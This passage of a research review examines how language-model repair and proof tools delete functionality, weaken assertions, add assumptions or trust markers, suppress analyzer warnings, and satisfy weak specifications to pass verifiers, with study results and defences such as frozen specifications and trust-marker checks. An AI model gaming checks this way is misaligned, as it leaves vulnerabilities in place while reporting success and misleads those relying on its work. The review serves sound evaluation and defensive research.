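Some apparent security gains became losses when the score combined security with working code. On the 1,140 tasks of the BigCodeBench benchmark, PromSec raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo programs that Bandit classified as secure from 75 to 85 percent. But the share that passed all their tests fell from 51 to 32 percent, and the share that were both secure and working fell from 32 to 24 percent. For GPT-4o, this combined score fell only from 38 to 36 percent. CodeGuard+ improved the combined score for two of the open models, but the researchers had told it which vulnerabilities to avoid.

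In one extreme case of deleted functionality, Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for a program that creates files containing random numbers. The unmodified model's program passed every test, but it used outside input in file paths without checking it, so an attacker could reach restricted directories. With CodeGuard+, the model produced only an import and a function declaration. The researchers point out that this code would pass all the security tests.

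To find out how common this was, they examined DeepSeek's results on BigCodeBench. The percentages they report imply that the unmodified model wrote 146 programs that worked but contained a vulnerability. The table shows how many of these programs each technique secured but broke, and how many of the broken ones simply lacked the vulnerable code.

| Technique | Secure but broken (of 146) | Broken by removing code |
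|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 21 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 |

Removed code accounts for 143 of the 183 failures (78 percent) across the four techniques. PromSec had the highest proportion and most resembles a repair loop, since it keeps revising code until a scanner finds nothing. Four techniques on one model are too few to show that the loop caused the deletions.

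### Cyclomatic complexity as a stand-in for preserved behavior

Tihanyi and colleagues recognized that passing ESBMC's checks did not show that a program still worked. They called it "ambitious" to expect proof that a patch leaves the original functionality intact, and noted that no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. A correct patch also has to change what happens on runs that trigger the vulnerability, so full equivalence would be the wrong test.

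Tihanyi and colleagues used two substitutes. At least one human expert inspected each patch in a sample of 1,337, and the researchers compared each program's cyclomatic complexity before and after the repair. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program. For a single function, it is one more than the number of branching points, such as `if` statements and loops. The researchers suggest that a large change in complexity may indicate a failed patch.

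The table applies this measure to `read_name`, treating the assertion as an annotation, not a branch. The loop counts as a branching point, so the table also shows a version that copies the name with one `memcpy` call. For patch C, the count includes the unreachable loop, as it would in a tool that reads the source text.

| Version | Complexity with the loop | Complexity with `memcpy` | Good inputs that keep their behavior (of 17) |
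|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| A | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 9 |

With `memcpy`, complexity rises from 1 to 2 for the correct patch (A) and stays at 1 for both deletions (B and C). Anyone who treats a change in complexity as a warning sign would therefore suspect A and trust B and C. With the loop, B lowers complexity by one, which might reveal the deletion, but C still leaves complexity unchanged.

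Expecting complexity to rise doesn't solve the problem, because D raises it exactly as much as A does. So does a patch that begins with `if (len >= 0) return -1;`. Since `len` is a byte and never negative, the condition is always true and the function does as little as C.

In the ESBMC-AI experiment, average complexity rose in all eight categories of bug, by between 0.65 and 2.26. For overflows in `fscanf`, a C function that reads formatted input from a file, the average went from 4.61 to 5.62. Tihanyi and colleagues had expected a rise of about one, since the usual fix adds one `if` statement. The averages suggest that the model, GPT-4o, mostly added checks rather than deleting large parts of the programs. Individual programs could still have lost code, and the new checks could have had the wrong limits.

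The human inspection is better evidence. ESBMC accepted 1,044 of the 1,337 patches, including 160 for overflows in `scanf`, which reads formatted input from the keyboard. The researchers report that all 160 were correct and preserved the program's original behavior. So a language model guided by a verifier doesn't always delete functionality, at least in AI-written C programs that averaged fewer than 85 lines. In the version published in 2025, Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues change their description of proving preserved functionality from "ambitious" to "challenging", and report that at least three experts reviewed each patch. But the reviewed sample covered only a small part of the 31,801 programs in which ESBMC had found a vulnerability.

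## Weakening the check instead of fixing the code

Patch E changes only the assertion in `read_name`, raising its limit from 16 to 255 so that it can never fail. This is check weakening, an edit that makes a check easier to satisfy instead of making the code satisfy it. Check weakening usually leaves the vulnerability in place even though the tool reports success, whereas a program that has lost functionality may be safe.

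### The forms of weakening

A deductive verifier proves an implication of roughly this shape:

```
precondition ∧ assumptions ∧ effect of the code  ⇒  assertions ∧ postcondition
```

An edit can make the implication easier to prove by weakening the conclusion on the right or strengthening the assumptions on the left. It can also replace the code, skip the proof or hide the result. The table shows each kind of edit applied to `read_name`.

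| Form | Example | Why the tool reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen or delete an assertion or postcondition | Change `len <= 16` to `len <= 255` | The new condition holds for every byte |
| Strengthen the precondition | Require `msg[0] <= 16` on entry | The verifier considers only calls with short names |
| Assume the goal | Put the assumption `len <= 16` above the assertion | The verifier discards every run with a longer name |
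| Trust the body | Mark `read_name` as trusted | The verifier accepts the postcondition without examining the code |
| Suppress the warning | Add a comment that silences the analyzer on the copying line | The analyzer no longer reports the flaw |
| Alter a program that was meant to stay fixed | Replace `msg[0]` with 0 | The proof is about a different program |

A stronger precondition makes the callers responsible for the name's length. If the verifier also checks them, each caller must prove that it never passes a long name, and verification fails for any caller that can't. This can be good design if a caller already validates the message. But if nobody verifies the callers, the length goes unchecked. The extreme case is a precondition of `false`, which lets any function body pass verification, just as contradictory assumptions do.

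Assumptions and preconditions are harder to catch than patch E. The memory-safety check rejects E, but an assumption removes the 239 bad inputs from that check too. The compiled program doesn't change, so it behaves as before on all 17 good inputs. A validator that combined a memory-safety proof with a comparison on good inputs would therefore accept a patch that repairs nothing. Replaying the PoC or comparing the assumptions before and after the patch would expose it.

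People who write proofs also use assumptions openly, as temporary placeholders. Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, used Claude to verify a doubly linked list in Verus, a deductive verifier for Rust. The number of unproved assumptions fell from 75 to 11, and the final verdict was "45 verified, 0 errors". They counted the remaining 11 assumptions and explained where each one was, but the verdict doesn't show them.

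### Checks against cheating in proof tools

Most of the evidence on check weakening comes from systems where a language model writes proofs. The model typically receives a program and its specification and adds the annotations the verifier needs, such as loop invariants.

Earlier systems of this kind asked the model to reproduce the whole program with annotations added, which let it change the code. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a model changed the starting value of a loop variable from `a+1` to `a`. The paper's system uses Dafny's own parser to strip the annotations from the model's output, and rejects the output unless the remaining code matches the original exactly. Even with this restriction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet verified 86 percent of the 782 programs in the DafnyBench benchmark, helped by the system's other features.

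A model can also leave the program alone and fake the proof. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, had models prove properties of distributed systems in Verus, and they use two checks:

- A tool called lynette parses the original task and the model's version and compares their structure. Function signatures, preconditions, postconditions, specification functions and executable code must all be identical. The model may add new proofs and specification functions, but it may not delete anything.
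- A second check rejects any trust marker that appears in the model's version but not in the task. Trust markers include `assume`, `admit` (which accepts the current goal without proof) and `external_body` (which tells Verus to trust a function without checking its body).

The second check is necessary because lynette is designed to ignore the inside of proofs, so that a model can prove a lemma in any way. The check covers only new markers because a task may legitimately contain trusted statements about hardware or an outside library. Strelbytska and colleagues also list disguises that the check catches, such as importing `admit` under the name `shh` or hiding `assume(false)` inside a macro.

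The model also cannot approve its own work. The model that writes the proof, the model that reviews it and the scripts that merge it run under three separate Unix accounts, and only the scripts can merge. To compare eleven models, the researchers used a simpler arrangement in which each model returned only the body of the proof and a program inserted it into an untouched copy of the file. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro still solved all 40 tasks.

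*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), which also concerns Verus, lists three similar policies: the specification must stay compatible, and a model may not add assumptions or infinite loops. Without the last rule, a model could satisfy any postcondition by adding an infinite loop.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave models only a specification and asked for the program and the proof. The tasks were in Dafny, Verus and Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. The model filled marked gaps in a template, and a validation script checked the text it wrote. If the script or the verifier found a problem, the model received the error message and tried again, usually up to a total of five attempts.

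The script looks for `assume(false)`, for Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, and for postconditions changed to `ensures true`. The researchers' sample Verus task uses `assume(false)` as the placeholder for the missing function body, so Verus on its own would accept the task unsolved. The researchers also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, which would comment out the specification between them, but no model tried this.

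Bursuc and colleagues then inspected five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and data source. They found no cheating beyond what the script had caught, but about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations of the original task. Similarly, *TLA-Verus* reports that 1,235 of the 13,608 properties that a language model translated into Verus and judged provable were trivial or vacuous and passed with an empty proof. A rule against changing the specification doesn't stop code from passing one that was too weak from the start.

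### Training a model to pass the verifier

Weak specifications matter more if the model is also trained to pass the verifier. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Tan (2026) used this method in a May master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. This is not the pass rate, because programs that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit.

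Tan read the model's answers to five held-out tasks to find out where the reward came from. Many of the verified answers were very short. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's whole program was `result := 0`. In another task, the specification contained a helper function that computed the remaining area of a farm, and the model simply called it.

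Returning 0 passes verification without solving the problem. A program that calls the helper is correct, since the helper always gives the right area, but the model gets full reward without working out the calculation. Bursuc and colleagues partly prevent this by using ghost functions, which exist only for the verifier, so the running program cannot call them.

The model did not loosen anything in either case. It satisfied the specification it was given, as did the program that always returned 0 in Vempaty and colleagues' example. Five tasks are also too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from weak specifications.

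Tan next used Claude Opus 4.5 to score 2,334 tasks for difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the problem, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. After training on the 1,149 tasks that passed this filter, the held-out reward peaked at only 0.247 and ended at 0.097. These lower rewards suggest that weak specifications had inflated the first result, but the filter also removed the easiest tasks, which would lower the reward anyway.

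In a later experiment, Tan gave a larger model up to four attempts per task and penalized cheating directly. An attempt lost 0.5 points for changing the specification or bypassing the verifier, while code that failed to compile scored 0, so an honest failure scored higher than cheating. The share of held-out tasks that the model verified within four attempts rose from 5.4 percent to a peak of 32.5 percent. However, the penalty applies only to cheating that the detector recognizes, so a program that returns 0 under a weak postcondition would still earn full reward.

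The temptation is greater if the model writes the specification itself. In Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, models received Dafny code and had to add a specification that the code satisfied. The researchers compared each result with a reference specification, using two conditions that Dafny can check:

```
reference precondition  ⇒  new precondition
reference precondition ∧ new postcondition  ⇒  reference postcondition
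```

The first condition requires the new specification to cover every input that the reference covers, and the second requires it to guarantee at least as much about the result. The table shows results for the largest model, which had 14 billion parameters.

| Training | Specifications that Dafny verified | Specifications at least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
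| Examples, then reward for passing Dafny | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Examples, then reward for passing Dafny and for strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Yan and colleagues found that rewarding models for passing Dafny raised the verification rate by 30 percentage points but the share of strong specifications by only 3. The models left out clauses that Dafny could not prove and wrote trivial ones, such as a postcondition that −1.111 equals −1.111. Adding a reward for specification strength lowered the verification rate by about 7 percentage points and raised the share of strong specifications by 18. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications, so a specification could fall short of its reference and still be adequate.

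Yan and colleagues also analyzed 115 failures from a 3-billion-parameter model. They classified 60 specifications as weak, 51 as unverifiable and 4 as trivial. Three of the trivial ones were `ensures true`, and the fourth stated that a value equals itself. Searching for `ensures true` would have found only 3 of the 64 weak or trivial specifications.

This suggests that once training discourages blatant weakening, most of what remains looks reasonable. For example, the model's precondition for a function that processes weather data listed the required fields and ruled out negative humidity and pressure, whereas the reference required every reading to be at least −273.15. The result doesn't show that trivial specifications are rare in general, because the researchers had already trained this model with the reward for strength. The count of 60 may also be too high, since it includes cases where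 the comparison with the reference failed for technical reasons.

### From proofs to security patches

A security patch has to change the program, so a rule that executable code must stay identical would reject every real repair. Only the part of these checks that protects the specification can be reused. But production code rarely has a formal specification. It has assertions, tests and analyzer settings, and some of these are in the same files that the repair tool must edit.

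Looking for new trust markers works well here. A validator can list the assumptions, suppression comments and disabled tests before and after a patch and reject any additions. The comparison from *Re:Form* also works wherever the verifier can read both versions of a condition. It would reject patch E, because "at most 255" does not imply "at most 16", but it would allow a patch to make a postcondition stronger.

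The rates carry over to repair much less well. A model that must prove a program correct but cannot change it has no legitimate way to succeed if the program is wrong, whereas a repair model can fix the code. That probably makes weakening the check less common in repair, at least when the fix is easy. But the designer of a proof benchmark can prevent the model from editing the specification, while a repair agent often has permission to edit the whole repository.

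### Assertions that are wrong

A rule against editing assertions works less well when an assertion is part of the program's behavior. Suppose a team ships `read_name` with its assertion enabled. A message with a long name stops the program before the copy begins, so an attacker can crash the service but can't overwrite memory. If a tool deleted the assertion because it kept failing, the same message would cause an overflow instead of a crash. Patch A is better than either version because it rejects the long name and lets the program continue.

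The assertion may also be wrong. Suppose it required a length of at most 8, although the buffer holds 16 bytes. Names of 9 to 16 bytes would crash the program even though they fit, and the right repair would raise the limit to 16. The over-strict guard in the fbc compiler was a defect of this kind. Raising the limit is the same kind of edit as patch E, so a validator that forbids all loosening of checks would reject it. The tool could then pass only by refusing or shortening valid names, as patch D does. A rule against weakening checks can therefore push a tool toward deleting functionality.

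For `read_name`, the memory-safety check can show which limit is correct. If the assertion stays enabled, a limit of 16 prevents every overflow and a limit of 255 prevents none. But this works only because the buffer's size provides an independent standard. If an assertion caps a discount at 50 percent, nothing in the code shows whether 50 is the right number, so someone who knows the business has to decide.

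A tool therefore needs a way to report that a check is wrong without being able to change it. Strelbytska and colleagues let the model that writes proofs declare a property false, and a second model with no memory of the first one's work examines the claim. In one case, the property was that a group of computers never has two leaders in the same election term. The first model declared it false and gave a ten-step counterexample. The second model retraced the steps and found that the specification did not allow the first one. The first model then proved the property in one more round.

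The proof revealed a different problem, a mistake in the specification that prevented any computer in a group of two or more from becoming a candidate. There could never be two leaders, so the property was vacuously true. Freezing the specification had kept the model from cheating, but the useful result was finding that the specification needed repair.

### Suppressed warnings

Static analyzers raise this problem more often because many of their warnings are false. Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *CodeCureAgent*, built a system that is allowed to suppress warnings. They tested it with GPT-4.1 mini on 1,000 warnings from the analyzer SonarQube in 106 Java projects. One agent decides whether a warning is true or false. A second agent repairs the code if the warning is true and otherwise suppresses the warning, usually with the comment `//NOSONAR`. The system then builds the project, reruns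 SonarQube and runs the tests.

Suppressing a warning is sometimes the right response. In one project, SonarQube reported a private field as unused, and its documentation advised removing it. But a library was using the field to generate a constructor and other methods, so a tool that had to fix every warning would have removed the field and broken the program. A later version of SonarQube stopped reporting this false alarm.

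The system classified 304 of the 1,000 warnings as false, and 303 of the suppressions passed all three checks. A suppression could hardly fail them, since it is a comment that removes the warning by definition and does not change what the program does. When a researcher inspected 100 of the suppressed warnings by hand, 19 were valid. Of 191 warnings that the system had classified as true, only 5 were misclassified. The checks thus provide almost no protection where the system makes most of its classification errors. Nevertheless, the 303 suppressions make up nearly a third of the 968 "plausible fixes" in the headline result.

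Joos and colleagues treat a wrong suppression as a missed repair, which they consider less harmful than an unwanted change to the program. That is reasonable for a style problem, but suppressing a warning about a real vulnerability also hides it from the next person who runs the analyzer. SonarQube classified only 12 of the 1,000 warnings as vulnerabilities, so the 19 percent error rate may not hold for security warnings.

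The system can also edit a failing test if it concludes that the test is wrong. In one case this was justified, because a test that simulated Windows did not handle Windows line endings. A fix for a security warning in the trip-planning program OpenTripPlanner carried a subtler risk. The program unpacked archives without limiting their size, which left it open to a zip bomb, a small file that expands to an enormous size. The agent added limits on archive size and compression ratio, but two tests exceeded the ratio limit, so the agent raised it until they passed. Passing those tests does not show that the limit is low enough to stop a zip bomb.

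A suppression is a claim that the analyzer is wrong, so a repair tool should report it as one instead of counting it as a fix. A reviewer other than the patch's author should decide whether to accept it. A second model may be good enough to review suppressed style warnings, but an error rate anywhere near 19 percent would justify asking a person to review security warnings. The suppression should also cover as little code as possible. Joos and colleagues tell their agent to prefer `//NOSONAR`, which affects one line, because an annotation on a whole class can also silence warnings about code added later.

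### What freezing the specification leaves open

Patch E fails if the validator for `read_name` keeps the assertion and the list of enabled checks where the repair tool cannot edit them, and rejects new preconditions, assumptions, trust markers and suppressions. The other edits in this section's table that leave the overflow in place also fail under these rules.

Patch B also fails as written, because it deletes the assertion. But a tool can restore the assertion, add patch A's guard and still leave out the copy:

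```c
int len = msg[0];
if (len > 16) return -1;
assert(len <= 16);
return len;
```

This version satisfies the frozen assertion and never writes outside the buffer, but it still preserves only one of the 17 good inputs. Patches C and D pass unchanged because neither modified a check.

Freezing the postcondition from the first section would stop this version of B, but C and D would still pass. Freezing keeps the original requirements in place, but it can't add a requirement that `read_name` still accept a 12-byte name.

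## How often language models produce these patches

Nobody seems to have counted functionality deletions by language models the way Qi and colleagues counted GenProg's. The closest evidence comes from researchers who re-examined patches that had passed an automatic check, either with better tests or by reading the code. They found that between a fifth and nine tenths of these patches were wrong, depending on the study, but the headline figures usually combine several kinds of mistakes.

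Suppose the PoC for `read_name` is a message with a 17-byte name. Patch D blocks it but removes existing behavior. A second patch blocks it by rejecting only names of length 17, so the fix is incomplete. A third patch adds the right guard and still does all the copying, but it changes behavior by returning 16 for every valid name. A reviewer would mark all three as accepted but wrong, although only patch D deletes functionality.

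The studies also use different denominators. Some report these patches as a share of accepted patches, while others report them as a share of all attempts, including ones that any validator would reject.

### When a patch only has to stop the crash

In April 2025, Meta released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. All of them came from fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs until one makes it crash. Meta tried a simple patch generator on the 113 easier cases, where the cause lay within one function. The language model received a list of the functions that were active when the program crashed, and their source code, and rewrote one of them. The generator accepted the result if the program compiled and no longer crashed on the input that had crashed it, but didn't run the project's own tests.

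Meta then fuzzed each program with an accepted patch for ten minutes and used a debugger to compare its internal values with those of the version the developers had fixed. For every model tested, around 60 percent of the vulnerabilities received a patch that passed the generator's own checks, but only 5 to 11 percent received one that also passed the fuzzing and the debugger comparison. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, the rate fell from 61.1 to 5.3 percent.

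Security experts also read 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing, and judged only 5 of them correct. Ten minutes of fuzzing is therefore very weak evidence that a patch is right. Fuzzers report crashes, and a function that returns on its first line is unlikely to crash. The debugger comparison passed all 5 correct patches, but also passed 7 of the 39 wrong ones.

Meta describes some of the wrong patches as "cheating": the model changed or removed code so that the crash could not happen, without fixing its cause. Meta doesn't say how many there were, but reports that cheating became more frequent when the model had to retry within the same conversation. As one remedy, Meta suggests letting the model answer that it cannot fix the bug, though this might lower the success rate.

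*PatchIsland* (Kim, Min et al., 2026) describes a similar problem in the patching system that Team Atlanta, a group led from Georgia Tech, entered in the AI Cyber Challenge. The system runs several agents and submits the first patch that passes its checks. During development, some agents produced patches quickly by removing a function or returning early, and these patches tended to pass when a project had few functional tests. They would have dominated the results if all the agents had run at once, so the team ran the more reliable agents first.

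Neither account gives a rate, but together they suggest that deletion is likely when the model keeps retrying against the same check, the check includes few tests of normal behavior, and the tool accepts the first patch that passes. An ordinary repair loop can easily meet all three conditions.

### When it also has to pass the project's tests

The contest analysis *SoK* used a stricter validator to test the two reference agents mentioned in the first section, neither of which was a contestant. One was Claude Code version 1.0.88 (labeled CC in the paper). The other was MultiRetrieval (MR), a minimal agent that searches the source code and writes a patch, taken from Team Atlanta's system. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model. For each of the contest's 63 vulnerabilities, the agents received a PoC and a crash report, and their patches had to compile, stop the PoC and pass functional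 tests. Experts then rejected 38 percent of the Claude Code patches that passed and 46 percent of MultiRetrieval's.

The researchers describe the causes but don't count them. They list ten vulnerabilities as examples of "functionality deviation". One patch to an image library produced the wrong colors along edges. Another, to a library that unpacks archives, rewrote relative links as absolute ones when it should only have checked where they pointed. Both patches changed results without removing a feature. A patch to the networking program shadowsocks came much closer to deletion, because an extra `break` statement made part of the encoding logic unreachable, but the researchers classify that error as "introducing new bugs". Even a full count of functionality deviations would therefore not show how often patches delete functionality.

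Anyone who counted removed code as a failure would also have marked some correct patches wrong. The organizers had planted a few backdoors, and the correct repair was to delete them.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the human review with tests. Its benchmark, PVBench, contains 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects, each with the test that the developers wrote for their own fix. Three repair tools, each paired with GPT-4.1 and then with Claude Sonnet 4, made five attempts at every vulnerability. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests, 1,250 (42.3 percent) failed the developers' new test. The failure rate was between 32 and 50 percent for all six pairings. The PHP example in the first section comes from this study.

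The researchers compared the 1,250 failures with the developers' fixes and attributed 680 to violations of the program's specification, 515 to a wrong root cause and 55 to poor coding practice. Developers usually build the new tests from the PoC, so the tests check what the program does on an input that used to crash it. The 680 is therefore not a count of lost functionality. For example, the PHP call `range(9.9, '0')` already failed before the patch. A patch that makes it raise an error removes nothing that used to work, but the call still doesn't return the list of numbers it should.

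Some of the new tests also compare the exact text of an error message, so a patch that rejects a malformed file in different words might fail. Other patches may break a good run that neither the old nor the new tests cover. The figure of 680 could therefore be higher or lower than the number of patches that broke good runs.

PVBench also gives the best available figure for check weakening in real repairs. Yu and colleagues read the 1,702 patches that passed even the new tests and found that 172 of them, or 10 percent, got around a check instead of fixing the bug. For failing assertions, these patches often deleted the assertion or changed a variable just before it to make the condition true. For out-of-bounds accesses, they often allocated far more memory than the program needed. Allocating extra memory doesn't change a check, so not all 172 count as check weakening in the sense used here.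 Adding all 172 to the patches that failed the new tests brings the share of wrong patches to 48 percent.

### Valid input turned away

*ContraFix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest counts of lost behavior. It compares the team's own repair tool with an earlier one, AgenticRepair, on SEC-Bench, a set of 200 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. To be accepted, a patch had to compile, stop the PoC and pass the benchmark's regression tests. Two annotators labeled every accepted patch without knowing which tool had written it. They initially agreed on 85 percent of the labels and settled the rest by discussion.

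ContraFix, using GPT-5-mini, had 184 accepted patches, of which 107 were correct, 44 were incomplete, and 33 were "behavior-regressive", meaning that they removed the trigger by rejecting or changing valid behavior. AgenticRepair did far worse with a larger model, GPT-5.2. Of the 150 accepted patches that it would have handed to a developer, 47 were correct, 22 were incomplete, and 81, more than half, were behavior-regressive.

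One ContraFix patch in the regressive group was for OpenJPEG, an image library. The header of one image format contains a width, a height and a maximum value, which may appear on one line or several. The patch rejects any file that doesn't have all three on the same line, which stops the malicious file but also rejects valid ones. Like patch D, this patch to a real program adds a check that is too strict.

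ContraFix's low rate is probably due to the evidence it gives the model. The tool makes small changes to the PoC until it has one version that still crashes and another that runs safely through the same code. It then compares the values of variables in the two runs. In a bug in the mruby interpreter, a call with 62 arguments was safe and one with 63 was not, so the model could see where the limit belonged. For `read_name`, the equivalent would be seeing length 16 succeed and length 17 fail, and a model with that information has little reason to choose patch D's limit of 8. However, ContraFix uses the safe inputs only as guidance. It accepts a patch based on the crashing inputs and the regression tests, so a guard that also blocks the safe input can still pass.

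AgenticRepair's patches had 2.2 times as many separate edits on average as ContraFix's, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it often combines several plausible repairs in one patch. Each extra guard could reject valid input. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction because the tools use different models and methods, and ContraFix's developers ran the comparison.

Off-by-1 Labs, a research group at the password-manager company 1Password, tested newer models on harder bugs. As 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, the group chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in programs such as Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Each needed changes in several places. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts, and the researchers excluded 400 in which a model appeared to have looked up the official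 patch. They sorted the remaining 6,080 by outcome:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability fixed, other behavior unchanged | 26.0% |
| Vulnerability fixed, other behavior wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Vulnerability not fixed, new vulnerability introduced, or both | 53.9% |

Among the patches that closed the hole safely, 44 percent therefore changed something they should have left alone. Some rejected valid inputs. Others changed how the program parsed expressions, or replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones. That last change can allow more values than before, so the 20.1 percent measures changed behavior, not only lost behavior. The paper also has no breakdown of behavior changes within the 53.9 percent.

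These figures cover all attempts, not just those that passed a validator, and the researchers deliberately put false information about the cause or the fix in some prompts. The share of clean fixes rose to 31 percent with only correct guidance and was 15 percent with incorrect guidance. The rates also varied widely among the six vulnerabilities, so the averages are a poor guide to the rates for an ordinary bug.

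The CyberScoop article *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported that 47 percent of patches succeeded without introducing new problems, but that figure appears to combine clean fixes with patches that changed other behavior.

More than a third of the patches in the first two groups, including some of the clean fixes, were "fragile" because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. For a bug in Spring AI, both models often escaped certain characters in the user's input when they should have replaced the unsafe component that evaluated it. Keith Hoodlet of Off-by-1 Labs says in eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* that about 17 percent remained after removing the fragile patches. As quoted, he calls this a share of the clean fixes, but the figures fit a share of all attempts much better.

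### A study in which behavior mostly survived

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It evaluated 319 patches that Gemini Flash wrote for 64 Java vulnerabilities (the paper gives the model version as both 2.0 and 3.0). The patches averaged 0.832 on functionality, measured as the share of tests passed relative to the developers' own fix, but only 0.251 on security. By these scores, the typical failed patch keeps the program working but leaves the vulnerability open.

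The median functionality score was even higher, at 0.999. Much of the shortfall in the average probably comes from the 42 patches that didn't compile. If those scored zero, the others averaged about 0.96.

Of the 80 patches that passed the security check, only one broke a test. If the model had been securing programs by deleting features, many more patches should have passed the security check and then failed the tests. Al-Maamari identified 4 of 319 patches that removed too much functionality, and those didn't fix the vulnerability either. He also found no significant correlation between the security and functionality scores, and argues that developers should not accept lost functionality in exchange for a fix.

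This is good evidence that a language model has no general habit of deleting code. Three features of the study limit how far it contradicts the others:

- The model answered once, with no checker to satisfy and no retries. Meta saw cheating increase with retries, and this setup had none. The prompt also told the model to preserve all original functionality.
- Passing the tests settled whether a patch preserved functionality. In the contest analysis, experts rejected around four in ten patches that had passed such tests. Nobody read Al-Maamari's 79 fully successful patches in the same way, so in the terms used here they are plausible, not known to be correct.
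- A patch counted as breaking functionality if it failed even one test. This is how 164 patches, just over half, could land in the category "insecure and breaking" while the median patch passed 99.9 percent of its tests. Al-Maamari attributes 143 of these to a wrong repair strategy that also changed the program's behavior.

The high average and the 143 behavior changes are compatible. Most of these patches seem to have changed a little, not removed a lot.

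### Newer models and better tools

Error rates differed among the systems that competed in the AI Cyber Challenge. The table shows the patches that counted toward each team's accuracy, excluding duplicates. A patch had to withstand the PoCs found by all the teams, so many of the failures may be incomplete fixes.

| Team | Patches counted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% |
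| Theori | 63 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |

Theori and Fuzzing Brain look much worse than they probably were, because most of their failures came in bursts on one or two challenges. Shellphish submitted only 11 patches, so it had time to filter them strictly and fuzz each one for five minutes. The two systems with both high accuracy and a fair number of patches were wrong 16 and 21 percent of the time, about half as often as the reference agents. According to *SoK*, the more accurate systems tended to replay several PoCs, fuzz the patched program or have a model review its own patch. *SoK* includes no experiment that separates the effects of these checks.

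Better models helped as well. In February 2026, researchers from Georgia Tech repeated the reference test on the same 63 vulnerabilities with ten combinations of agent and model (Team Atlanta, *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026). The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 vulnerabilities, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test, and about 20 percent of their accepted patches were wrong, down from 38 percent. The weakest fixed about 36 and still had an error rate of about 40 percent. The earlier result combined three runs and each new one came from a single run, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

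The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly better than Opus 4.5, while changing the agent used with a given model typically changed the result by only a few patches. The researchers also had a model choose among accepted patches from several agents. With three candidates, its selections matched or beat the best single agent. They attribute this to how clearly a clean repair differs from one that only suppresses the crash.

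Reviewers found 145 wrong patches across the ten combinations and recorded one or more reasons for each:

| Reason | Patches |
|---|---|
| Altered or broke functionality | 55 |
| Treated the symptom, not the cause | 38 |
| Guard missing or too weak | 28 |
| Wrong function or data type | 15 |
| Wrong security strategy | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

Altered functionality is the most common reason, accounting for 55 of the wrong patches, or 38 percent. Team Atlanta gives an example in which several agents deleted functionality: they added a correct check for a null pointer, but also an early return that skipped the rest of the function's work. It is unknown how many of the 55 are like this. Based on the number of correct patches, the ten combinations must have had between 500 and 600 accepted patches, so about one accepted patch in ten altered or broke functionality.

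The earlier test has no matching count, so it is impossible to say whether that is an improvement. Total errors fell, but lost behavior may have fallen faster or slower than other errors. Results from ContraFix and Off-by-1 Labs suggest that a stronger model does not necessarily solve the problem. GPT-5.2 broke valid behavior in 54 percent of accepted patches with one tool, while the smaller GPT-5-mini did so in 18 percent with another. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still changed unrelated behavior in a fifth of their attempts on difficult bugs. CyberScoop reported that the 1Password study left out Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, so the study's rates may be too high for the strongest models.

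### How much of this is deletion

The table brings the measurements together. Except in the last two rows, the percentages are shares of accepted patches.

| Study | Models | Checks already passed | Later found wrong | Wrong through lost or changed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Build, PoC, fuzzing | 39 of 44 (89%) | Not counted |
| *SoK*, Claude Code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Build, PoC, project tests | 20 of 53 (38%) | Not counted |
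| *SoK*, MultiRetrieval | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Build, PoC, project tests | 26 of 57 (46%) | Not counted |
| Team Atlanta | Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | Build, PoC, project tests | 145 (about 20 to 40%, by setup) | 55 (about 10%) |
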